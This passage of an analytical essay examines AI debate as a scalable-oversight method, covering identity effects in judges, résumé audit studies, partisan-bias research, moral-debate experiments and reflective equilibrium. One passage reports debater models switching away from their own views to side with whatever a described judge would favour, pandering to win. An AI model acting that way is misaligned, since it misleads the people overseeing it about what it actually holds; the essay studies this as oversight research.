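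The 8.6 points come from debates selected for speeches that could influence a verdict, so they do not measure the usual effect of rhetoric in debate. Liu and colleagues screened the altered debates with six AI judges and kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the device and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the ordinary debate, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or complain about the padding. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an unanswered trick, and a capable opponent might have reduced that effect.

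The study also did not test party loyalty or anything similar. The researchers chose not to target confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone.

### From factual questions to value questions

There is good reason to expect some of this to carry over to value questions, because the judges would be similar people reading similar transcripts with the same habits. Someone who notices when a debater dodges an objection about masks may well notice it in an argument about protest, and someone impressed by jargon in a detective story will probably still be impressed by it in a political debate. Experiments on factual claims are also relevant to the factual parts of a value debate, such as how long blockades delay ambulances.

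The weaknesses may carry over more easily than the gains. A debater can pad a speech on any subject but needs grounds for correcting a judge, and in the COVID-19 debates those grounds were mostly evidence. Rahman and colleagues had two language models identify the debaters' tactics, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases, far more often than any other tactic. Such evidence helps little in deciding how much disruption the public should accept.

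Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The value part of the highway question has no hidden text to consult. Debate can still help without one, since human accuracy rose in Carro and colleagues' own experiment even though the debaters had no privileged access to the answers. But those debaters were arguing about matters of record, on which a strong model is likely to know more than a layperson.

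The choice of topics is a more fundamental problem. Rahman and colleagues screened their claims for whether reliable sources could verify them, Liu and colleagues used stories with solutions, and Carro and colleagues used pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. To score the verdicts, all three groups needed questions with known right answers, which value questions lack. More experiments of this kind would make the estimates for factual questions more precise but would provide no evidence about value questions.

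No answer key can show whether the skill transfers, so the step rests on an assumption about how general the skill of judging is. Carro and colleagues tested a much shorter step and could not establish even that. After a debate on one narrow question, they asked some judges a different question on the same general topic. A judge who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft, for instance, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the p-value is 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of transfer. It doesn't show that transfer is absent, either, since a sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Still, if transfer is hard to demonstrate between two questions about supersonic aircraft, it is a large leap to assume that it occurs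 between aircraft and the right to protest.

Debate can also create an identity effect by correcting judges' factual beliefs. Suppose judges support a bill to impose criminal penalties for blocking a highway if the average ambulance delay is longer than they will tolerate, which is 5 minutes for Republicans and 20 for Democrats. Before the debate, everyone believes the average delay is 3 minutes, so both groups oppose the bill. The debate convinces everyone of the true figure, which is 12 minutes. Republicans now support the bill and Democrats still oppose it. Every judge is better informed, but a panel that showed no identity effect before the debate now splits along party lines.

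The same improvement in accuracy would have led the camps to agree if they had started with different beliefs about the delay and the true figure had been 3 minutes. So how well a debate corrects factual beliefs doesn't determine whether verdicts on a value question will vary with identity, even when those verdicts depend on a single fact.

Researchers could test part of the assumption by having the same judges decide both factual and value debates. They would measure each judge's accuracy in the factual debates, then change a party label in the value debates and see whether the more accurate judges are less likely to change their verdicts. A strong correlation would suggest a general skill of attending to the argument and ignoring the label, but it would not show that those judges tolerate the right number of minutes.

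## Experiments that change identity labels and hold the content fixed

If judges are randomly assigned to read the highway transcript with either a Republican or a Democratic sponsor, the two groups will be alike on average, and any difference in their verdicts too large to be chance must come from the label. Finding out why the label made a difference is much harder. Economists have argued about this for decades, partly over the résumé experiment that Irving and Askell proposed to adapt for debate.

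### The résumé experiment

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They used birth certificates to find distinctively White or African American names, and asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive but many people did not recognize as African American. For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave an African American-sounding name to one résumé in each pair.

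Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African American-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the applicants' records can't explain the gap.

The experiment does not show who deserved a call. The applicants did not exist, so their job performance could not be measured. The gap in calls would look the same whether employers were calling too few applicants from one group or too many from the other.

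Individual employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of advertisements, but nearly always because they called nobody. A test on debates can miss bias for the same reason. If the case for the highway bill is so weak that every judge rejects it, changing the sponsor's party will make no difference, even to judges who would let the party decide a closer debate.

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not determine why the names mattered. Employers might have disliked African American applicants, or they might have used race to guess at skills that a résumé doesn't show, which economists call statistical discrimination. They might also have been reacting to social class, but applicants whose names were more common among children of less educated mothers did not get fewer callbacks. Some employers might have stopped reading when they saw the name, which would help explain why a stronger résumé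 raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American-sounding ones.

For some purposes, it hardly matters why an identity label changes a decision. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, points out that US law does not let employers make assumptions about racial differences in traits they can't observe. An experiment that doesn't separate dislike from guesswork therefore still measures what the law counts as discrimination. Debate has no comparable rule. The judges of the highway debate haven't been told to ignore what a senator's party suggests about the senator's bill, and it isn't obvious that they should.

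### When one group is more varied than the other

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection to such experiments in 1993. Neumark sets it out with a simple model of hiring. An employer adds what the résumé shows, x, to a guess about what it doesn't show, and calls the applicant if the total exceeds a threshold c. The unseen part averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation σ, a measure of spread, may differ between them. An employer who discriminates also adds a penalty γ, a negative number, to one group's total. The share of a group that gets a call is then

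Φ((x + γ − c) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre.

Suppose there is no discrimination (γ is zero) and every résumé falls one unit short of the threshold. If σ is 1 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, employers call 15.9% of the first group and 10.6% of the second. They apply the same standard to both, but an applicant with a weak résumé needs unusually good hidden qualities to make up for it, and such qualities are more common in the more varied group. If every résumé is one unit above the threshold, the gap reverses, and employers call 84.1% of the first group and 89.4% of the second. A difference in spread can also hide real discrimination.

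The names still caused the gap in callbacks, but Heckman and Siegelman dispute that the gap shows employers rated one group lower.

Neumark proposes a correction for experiments that include both stronger and weaker résumés. Dividing by a larger σ shrinks the effect of any improvement in x, so employers should respond less to better qualifications in the more varied group. Comparing the responses for the two groups gives an estimate of the ratio of their σs, and from that of γ. The method assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied it to the ten studies they could find with suitable data. The housing estimates were robust to the correction, but just over half of the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed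 sign.

The same thing could happen in a debate. Suppose judges think that some of one party's bills are excellent and others dreadful, while the other party's are reliably mediocre. If the transcript makes a slightly weak case for the bill, more judges will support it under the first party's label, because it might still be excellent. If the case is strong, more will support it under the second party's label, because it is less likely to turn out dreadful. A researcher who tested a single transcript could therefore report favouritism towards either party, depending on how well the debaters argued. Testing the label change on stronger and weaker versions of the same case would be safer.

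### Party labels against policy content

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) describes experiments in which students read a news article about a welfare policy, either generous or stringent, and learned where the parties stood on it. The experiments were small, with 28 to 79 students in each, all strong partisans. Changing the policy from generous to stringent could move students' attitudes by 15% to 21%, but their own party's stated position overwhelmed this effect. The party's position also outweighed their ideological beliefs, even when they were thinking carefully.

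The students denied that their party had influenced them, but they believed it influenced other people, especially their opponents. Asking the judge therefore can't establish whether a label affected the verdict.

Cohen's results come from a few very committed students, and the influence of party labels varies widely between settings. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to find out why. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of the party label. Encouraging them to think harder, on its own, "did not measurably reduce party influence", according to the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the research, *Policy over party* (2026), though a small reduction could have gone unnoticed.

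The first finding is encouraging for debate, since a transcript contains far more information about a bill than a headline does. The second suggests that simply telling judges to concentrate won't help much. However, policy details can themselves be identity cues. Someone who reads that a welfare policy is generous may guess which party wrote it, and a label that adds nothing to that guess will have little effect, even though the judge may still be following the party.

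### When the label is evidence

Researchers often take an effect like Cohen's as a sign of politically motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion that suits their side. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that this inference is often unsound. They discuss two common designs. In one, researchers give everyone the same information but vary which party endorses it. In the other, they describe the same research methods to everyone but vary whether the study reached a politically welcome conclusion.

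Both designs rely on excludability, the assumption that the experimental change affects the outcome only through the cause being studied. Here that cause is motivation, so the change would have to affect people's judgments only by making them want a different answer. But a new endorser or a new conclusion also changes what a reasonable person would infer. The experiment measures only the sum of the effects of motivation and changed beliefs. A 10-point shift could come entirely from motivation, entirely from changed beliefs, or from a 25-point effect of motivation partly offset by a 15-point effect of changed beliefs in the other direction.

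A judge with no party loyalty can produce such an effect. Suppose this judge wants the highway bill to pass only if it will probably shorten ambulance delays. That depends on whether the senator can get money for clearing the roads, which the debaters don't know. The judge remembers that in this imaginary state, 60% of similar Republican bills got their funding and worked, compared with 30% of Democratic ones. The judge therefore gives the bill a 60% chance of working if its sponsor is a Republican and votes for it, but votes against it if the sponsor is a Democrat because the chance is then only 30%. If the parties' records were reversed, the judge would vote for the bill only when its sponsor was a Democrat.

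Suppose the transcript also includes a budget document, and bills that go on to work are nine times as likely to have one as bills that don't. The judge then multiplies the odds by nine, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The Republican bill's odds of working rise from 3:2 to 27:2, a probability of 93%. The Democratic bill's odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, or 79%. The judge now votes for the bill whichever party sponsors it, so the identity effect on the vote disappears.

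Tappin and McKay similarly found that information made the label matter less. Thinking harder without the document, by contrast, would have left the judge at 60% and 30%. Their results are what we would expect if people use party labels as evidence, but they don't rule out loyalty, since a loyal judge may also be swayed by good information.

Republican and Democratic judges may shift in opposite directions when a label changes because they remember different track records, or trust different people to report them, rather than out of loyalty. Cohen's fourth experiment is ambiguous in the same way. The party label affected students' views of the policy by changing what they assumed about its factual qualities and moral connotations. They may have filled gaps in a short article with reasonable guesses, or with whatever made their own party look good.

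### The dispute over partisan bias

Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments in which more than 18,000 participants evaluated nearly identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. Liberals and conservatives both rated the information more favourably when it supported their side, and to a similar degree. Baron and Jost replied that this need not be bias, because it is rational to judge new information partly by what one already believes.

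A numerical example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that harsher penalties deter blockades and comes across a study of unknown quality. Half of such studies are good and get the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are no better than a coin toss. If the study finds that penalties deter blockades, Bayes' rule gives a 62% chance that it is a good one. If a study with identical methods finds that they don't, the chance is only 26%. The reader rates the same methods very differently, even with no preference for either answer.

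In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) point out that Bayes' rule specifies how to combine new evidence with old beliefs, but not how much weight the evidence deserves. There are independent standards for judging evidence, and people who judged every study solely by whether they agreed with it would never learn anything. The meta-analysis therefore included experiments in which people evaluated the information itself and excluded those that measured only their general attitudes after reading. Ditto and colleagues also appeal to precedent, since psychologists routinely treat different ratings of identical material as evidence of bias, as in the résumé experiment.

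The reply is convincing against someone who uses agreement as the only standard, but the reader in the example does not. That reader discounts the unwelcome study but still learns from it, since their confidence falls from 90% to 79%. The meta-analysis also counted endorsements of specific policy proposals as evaluations, and a party label can be evidence about a proposal, as it was for the judge of the highway bill. It is harder to defend someone who has read a full description of a study's methods and still rates them differently.

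Whether an identity effect in a debate verdict counts as bias can depend on what the researcher asks. The sponsor's party may be relevant to whether the bill should pass. It is much harder to see why party should matter when judging which debater answered the other's objections better, so an identity effect there looks more like bias. However, the debater with the better answers may still be wrong about the bill.

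Dan Kahan distinguishes confirmation bias from politically motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence by whether it fits their group's position. The two usually look alike because group loyalty has already shaped people's beliefs. They should be easier to distinguish on new issues, where people have no existing beliefs to protect. Choosing new issues as debate questions is therefore useful, but it isn't enough in a party-label experiment, because a judge who has never thought about an issue may still have firm opinions about which party to trust.

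Kahan also rejects studies that show only that people kept their opinions after reading contrary evidence. Those people may have given the evidence proper weight and become less confident, or they may have already known it. Similarly, judges whose verdict is the same before and after a debate on gun control have not necessarily ignored the debate.

Baron and Jost also objected that the issues in the meta-analysis were not representative of political disagreement. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports four preregistered experiments designed to address this, each with more than 1,200 participants. In the first two, which used samples matched to the American population, liberals and conservatives responded similarly to party labels. In the third, which used a convenience sample, conservatives followed the labels more. The fourth used a representative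 sample and again found similar responses on most measures of ideology, except right-wing authoritarianism. If these results are a guide, a debate panel recruited for convenience could mislead us about which camp is more sensitive to labels. Even if both camps were equally sensitive, that would not reveal the cause, because both could be following the labels out of loyalty or using them sensibly.

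### If loyalty is the cause

Suppose a researcher could show that loyalty was behind a verdict that happened to be right. The philosophers Carter and McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* that something would still be wrong with the verdict. They distinguish having good reasons for a belief from properly basing the belief on those reasons. In one of their examples, Rae irrationally believes that only French mapmakers are reliable. Rae dismisses three pieces of evidence in an Italian mapmaker's work, then accepts the same three in a French mapmaker's work. Rae's conclusion may be true, and it rests on good evidence, but Rae accepted that evidence because of the mapmaker's nationality. Carter and McKenna conclude that the belief is unjustified.

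Rae has in effect taken part in a label-changing experiment. Carter and McKenna can call the result a failure because they stipulate that nationality is irrelevant to the quality of the maps. The judge who remembers which party's bills got their funding also responds to the label, but has a much better reason to. The philosophical argument therefore applies only once someone has settled whether the label is relevant, which the experiment cannot show.

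They also consider the objection that most people have to defer to somebody. They answer that deference is fine when there is reason to think the other person is more likely to be right, but that sharing someone's values is not such a reason, "at least on factual matters like global warming". The qualification matters for debate because it seems less foolish to listen to people who share one's values on a question like how much disruption the public should tolerate for the sake of protest. A judge who did so could produce an identity effect without making Rae's mistake.

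### Reading the result of a label change in debate

The right response to an identity effect depends on its cause. If the highway verdict changes because judges are loyal to their parties, removing the senator's party from the transcript should help. If it changes because the party is a clue to whether the bill will get its funding, removing the label takes away useful information, and having the debaters discuss the funding would be better.

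One way to separate loyalty from reasonable inference is to tell judges that a coin toss decided the transcript's party label. The label is then no evidence about the bill, so an impartial judge who believes the explanation should ignore it. Any remaining effect would be hard to defend as reasonable inference, but it might not be loyalty either, because some judges might doubt the explanation or fail to disregard the label.

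A null result is also hard to interpret. Some judges may not notice the label, just as Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that some employers never noticed the names. Asking judges afterwards which party sponsored the bill can help detect this. Loyalty and inference can also cancel out within a single judge. A Democrat who wants Democratic bills to succeed, but doubts that this one will be funded, may give the same verdict under either label.

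Even a null result precise enough to count as a pass applies only to the cue that the researcher changed. Judges who take sides as soon as they read about the climate activists in the highway transcript may ignore the senator's party. The experiment would then find no effect of the party label, even though the panel had divided along party lines before the senator was mentioned. Replacing the activists with truckers would test the activist cue, but it would also change the facts of the example, such as the size of the vehicles and how long they take to move.

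## Debates on moral questions that have no answer key

Irving and Askell's dilemma, that developers most want debate where nobody can check its answers, also affects the choice of judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they suggest that a developer could look for good judges by comparing people's verdicts with those of experts, or of people who had more time to think. They would like such a filter to work without an independent source of truth, but they concede that researchers would need one to test it. In a comment on UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai similarly asked how anyone could measure judges' error rates without knowing the true answers.

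One option is to test whether judges can identify the sincere debater instead of the right answer. Irving and Askell's article includes an informal debate about how fast quantum computers could solve a certain class of logic problems, a question with no proven answer. Both debaters held the same belief, but one argued for it and the other lied. Every judge identified the sincere debater, but they reached the right answer only if the debaters' shared belief is true.

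### Debaters with views of their own

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, applied this idea to moral and other subjective questions. They began with 300 questions, most of them from MoralChoice, a collection of short scenarios in which someone has to choose between two actions. The rest were moral dilemmas from cognitive science papers and contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

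The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. This filter kept the questions that the models answered consistently, and some of those are not very contentious. In one, a personal trainer must decide whether to exaggerate their certifications to a client who asks about them.

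Before a debate, the researchers asked a model to choose a side to defend, told it that the goal was to persuade the judge, and described a judge who would probably disagree with it. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, they described a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched from their own view to the side that the described judge would favour. When the researchers left out the description, the models rarely switched.

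This is an identity effect, but it occurs in the debaters' choices, before any judge reaches a verdict. Most identity-sensitivity tests would miss it because they hold the transcript fixed. Suppose Republican and Democratic judges reach the same verdicts on one transcript of the highway debate, so the panel passes the test. If the debaters knew who was judging, they might still write one transcript for Republicans and a different one for Democrats, and the verdicts could then diverge.

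The debates had three turns per side. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged all of them under instructions to be analytical and objective. It never played the vindictive character or any other. But in the published debate prompts, the debaters still had instructions to convince the judge in the description, so a debater might have appealed to a desire for revenge that the actual judge didn't have.

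All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest an analogy with people, who find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but they doubt how far it applies to language models. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5-chat compared isolated arguments, while the judge read whole debates, in which an opponent's reply can weaken an argument that looks good by itself.

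### Why winning is not accuracy

Let vᵢ be the judge's verdict in debate i, sᵢ the side that a particular debater defended, and rᵢ the right answer. Then

win rate = share of debates in which vᵢ = sᵢ,

accuracy = share of debates in which vᵢ = rᵢ.

The researchers assigned or recorded every sᵢ, but nobody had the rᵢ. Without them, the win rate only loosely constrains the judge's accuracy. Suppose that every question has a right answer, and that a debater argues each side of every question equally often, so it is right half the time, and wins 70% of its debates. The judge's accuracy could be as high as 80%, if the debater wins every debate in which it is right and 40% of those in which it is wrong. It could also be as low as 20%, if the debater wins 40% of the debates in which it is right and all of those in which it is wrong.

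Carro and colleagues' comparison uses the debater's belief in place of the right answer. To calculate the judge's accuracy from it, we would have to know how often those beliefs are true. Suppose a judge sides with the models' view in 70% of debates, regardless of whether that view is right. If the models are right on 90% of the questions, the judge's accuracy is 66%. If they are right on 30%, it is 42%. We would need most of an answer key to know which figure is closer.

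It isn't even clear that sincerity made the debaters more persuasive. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal, but an impartial judge would also keep choosing the same side if it had the better case. The researchers did not ask the judge for its view beforehand, so they could not tell these two explanations apart.

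The judge's preferences could also explain why debaters seemed to do better when they argued sincerely. Suppose all four debaters and the judge think the trainer shouldn't lie, and the judge chooses that side 85% of the time no matter who defends it. Debaters who argue for their own view then win 85% of the time, and those who argue against it win 15%, even if belief has no effect on how well they argue. Researchers could check this with questions on which two debaters disagree. If a side wins more often when the debater who believes in it defends it than when the other debater does, and the two are otherwise equally skilled, sincerity probably helps.

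The quality ratings don't solve the problem, since someone can make a clear, relevant and well-supported case for the wrong action. The ratings also come from another language model. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likens having language models grade each other's moral sensitivity without ground truth to having students mark each other's homework. The 2025 results would favour the models' own views if we treated persuasiveness as a sign of truth, but the opposite views if we used argument quality instead.

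Telling the judge to be objective removed any persona it might have adopted, but not the opinions it had picked up in training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models match people's moral judgments fairly well when people agree. When people disagree, the models tend towards the majority opinion and miss much of the variety in people's views. A model judge told to be objective may therefore bring a majority view to a contested question without appearing partisan.

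### Consistent verdicts and better ones

Without an answer key, researchers can still check whether a verdict depends on something that ought to be irrelevant, such as who speaks last. In Carro and colleagues' debates with alternating speeches, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, also found that speaking order mattered when models tried to agree on who was at fault in everyday disputes, with no separate judge. The disputes came from 1,000 Reddit posts chosen because commenters disagreed strongly about them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 3.1% of the disputes, compared with 28.2% for Claude. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed much more readily to what others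 had said, and its verdicts depended strongly on the order of speaking. These results show that the procedure affects the verdict, but they don't show which procedure gives the right verdict.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tests whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also looks for structural conditions that a competent moral reasoner should meet, because a single set of human answers can't serve people with different values. A natural next step would be to train models to be more consistent, in the hope of improving their judgment too.

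De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, give a reason to doubt that it will. They used a language model to extract moral conflicts from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic solver confirmed that, in the formal versions of 156 conflicts, a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

A small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared the arguments in pairs and chose the better one in each, and its reward was based on these choices. It saw every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if its preference changed with the order. The model was rewarded for arguing well in its own judgment, whether or not its conclusion was right.

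The researchers then tested the model on other material. They also tested the untrained model with four targeted examples of good answers in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepts the framing of a person asking for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
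| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable figure |

Training more than halved the reversals, and the model also gave more direct advice. But it became somewhat easier to sway through a question's framing, remained about as likely to side with the narrator, and did slightly worse on the fables. The contrast was sharper with examples in the prompt. Even four randomly chosen examples reduced reversals to 4.3% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 81.4%.

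De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat the last three rows of the table as measures of validity, but they measure it only indirectly. The model scored its own acceptance of framing at 5.2% before training, while a larger model scored the same answers at 54.3%. Both found an increase after training. The narrator test is another consistency test, because it checks whether the model changes sides when the other party tells the story. Only the fables have an answer key, and it records each fable's traditional moral, which need not be true. The researchers themselves write that the model's verdicts "are not moral ground truth".

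The experiment therefore shows that a model can become much more consistent in one respect without improving on anything else the researchers could check, but not that the model became worse at deciding contested moral questions. The experiment was small, with one model and a single run of each version of the training.

After training, the model was more consistent when it decided dilemmas itself but less consistent when it judged other people's arguments. Swapping the order of two human-written arguments changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who tested only the model's own moral verdicts would have seen an improvement, even though the model had become less reliable as a debate judge.

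### Four accounts of a correct verdict

None of these experiments had an answer key for contested moral questions, though the questions may still have answers. What an identity effect shows depends on what, if anything, makes a verdict correct, and on the kind of effect. In the highway debate, for example, the same judges might change their verdict when the senator's party changes, or Republican and Democratic judges might disagree about an identical transcript.

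Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, writes that "we cannot make actions right by agreeing that they are". On this view, there may be a fact about whether the state should punish people who block a highway. If there is, and Republicans and Democrats give opposite verdicts on the same bill, one group is wrong. The earlier calculation of the minimum error then applies in full, since the right answer is the same for both. If a verdict changes when the senator's party label changes, one of the two verdicts is also wrong, unless the party affects what the bill would do.

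If moral realism is true, the absence of an identity effect shows very little. A panel of slaveholders from two rival parties could have agreed in every debate about whether slavery was permissible, and passed the test with no gap between the parties. A large gap would not be a reason to give up on realism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* points out that the mere fact that people disagree is no challenge to it. But Irving and Askell say this objective sense of "good" is not yet available as a training target, so in practice a developer who believes in moral facts still has no answer key.

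Irving and Askell prefer to define the right answer as the one a person would reach in reflective equilibrium. It is hard to say whether such reflection provides an independent standard. If it does, the standard may differ from judge to judge, so a split between Republicans and Democrats need not involve any error. If a judge's verdict changes with the senator's party, the change is an error only if the judge would reject it on reflection. Some judges would be embarrassed to learn that they had decided based on the party label, but others might still believe, after careful thought, that a party's record is a good reason to trust its bills.

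On this account, a panel can be wrong because it shows no identity effect. Let d again be the share of debates in which the right answer differs between the two camps, and let g be the average gap between the camps' verdicts, measured debate by debate. The triangle inequality gives

average error ≥ ½ × (d − g),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose that Republicans and Democrats would reach opposite conclusions on reflection in a fifth of the debates, but the panel's verdicts never differ. Then d is 0.2, g is zero, and at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. For example, the Democrats may have gone along with a verdict that they would reject after more thought. A developer who trained the panel to agree would be training some of its members to misreport their values.

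A verdict might instead be correct because a fair procedure produced it. This is one form of constructivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* lists among the alternatives to realism. In a lottery, for example, nobody is the rightful winner until a fair draw has taken place. If fairness requires judges to ignore the senator's party, a label effect means the debate was unfair and its verdict has no authority. The identity-sensitivity test is then directly relevant to correctness, but it doesn't establish that the opposite verdict is correct, just as proof that a draw was rigged doesn't show who should have won.

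A split between Republican and Democratic judges would be less of a problem if debate is treated as a fair procedure. Voters in an election also divide by party, and we don't usually call the result unfair, though we might if someone had selected the voters to favor one side. For debate, the similar concern is how the developer chose the panel. Irving and Askell also suggest that correctness can be local. In a game where one player entrusts money to another, for instance, the right amount to return may depend on the community. Panels from two communities could then reach different verdicts that are both correct.

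If the highway panel showed no identity effect of either kind, it would have met one condition of fairness. The debate could still have been unfair because one side spoke last, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, or because one debater was much more skilled. People could also disagree about which conditions fairness includes, which is another value question.

Finally, there may be no correct verdict. Moral nihilists deny that there are any moral truths, and many non-cognitivists hold that a moral statement expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. If either view is right, the debaters could still be wrong about ambulance delays, but once the facts were settled, neither verdict on the bill would be a mistake. An identity-sensitivity test therefore could not measure the verdict's moral accuracy, whether or not it found an effect.

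A developer could still use the test to learn whose attitudes the verdicts pass on to the system in training. If Republican judges reward arguments for penalties and Democratic judges reward arguments against them, the panel's party balance will influence what the debaters learn to say. A developer who sees no right answer may still want to prevent that, perhaps so that people in both parties will accept the system. In that case, the developer's reason for wanting the panel to pass the test is political and unrelated to accuracy.

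## Whether longer reflection supplies an independent standard

Reflective equilibrium is the account of a correct moral verdict that researchers could come closest to putting into practice. They can't look up the moral facts about blocking a highway, but they can give the judges of the highway debate two more weeks, a good briefing and people to argue with, and then ask for a second verdict. The second verdicts would be a reflective standard, a stand-in for ground truth that researchers could use to check the first. But they would learn little from this check if the same loyalties shaped both sets of verdicts.

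### Adjusting judgments and principles

Nelson Goodman first described reflective equilibrium as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and brought it into moral philosophy, where it is now the dominant method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. It begins with considered judgments, which are moral opinions formed in good conditions. For Rawls, the person should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that would explain these judgments. Wherever a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other.

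Suppose a judge in the highway debate thinks the state should jail climate activists who block a road but leave alone truckers who do the same. The judge considers the principle that the state may punish any protest that holds up ambulances. This supports jailing the activists, but also the truckers. The judge could accept that, or amend the principle to excuse people protecting their livelihoods. But the amended principle would also excuse fishing crews who block the road because warming seas have ruined their catch, so the judge has to decide whether to accept that too. This continues until the judge's principles and judgments agree.

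If the judge only resolves a few inconsistencies, the result is a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide equilibrium, the judge must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. The judge may have to give up any of the original judgments. Rawls wrote that "it is doubtful whether one can ever reach this state", so an experiment with real judges can only approximate a wide equilibrium.

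Irving and Askell define the target of alignment by imagining people who have had their biases pointed out and have all the knowledge in the world and as long as they like to think. But they say it is unclear whether this is a well-defined concept for humans, and they cite the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a person is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If there is no such agent, removing the errors may not leave a settled answer. What someone concludes after more thought might depend on which argument they heard first or whom they talked to.

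### Where reflection starts

Two people can follow the method faultlessly and reach opposite conclusions because they began with different judgments. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give an extreme example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. Someone who begins convinced that killing at random is morally required could bring every other opinion into line with that one, and the result would be coherent but monstrous. Republicans and Democrats start much closer together, but party and upbringing influence people's initial judgments and so may influence their conclusions.

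Rawls's proposal to discard judgments that people hold with little confidence could make this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels the appeal of equality and liberty, but only hesitantly. The rule would discard the hesitant judgments, which might have changed this person's mind. A party loyalist may be in a similar position if the opinions they hold most firmly are those they have heard most often from their own side.

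The philosopher G. A. Cohen (no connection with the welfare-policy experiments) found a troubling example in his own career, which he recounts in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he could have done his graduate work at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting. Oxford philosophers at the time put great weight on the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which hold for some more substantial reason. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that truths could be sorted this way. In his second year, Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments against the distinction and decided that they were not good. He later reflected that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not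 believe that this was an accident.

Cohen had done much of what a reflective standard requires of a judge. He had read the opposing case and replies from both sides, and he had tried not to believe anything merely because he wanted to. The Harvard students had presumably been just as careful. Yet after years of training and argument, many people at both universities seem to have agreed with their teachers. The evidence for this is only Cohen's impression of his generation, and some students, though not Cohen, may have chosen the university whose views they already shared.

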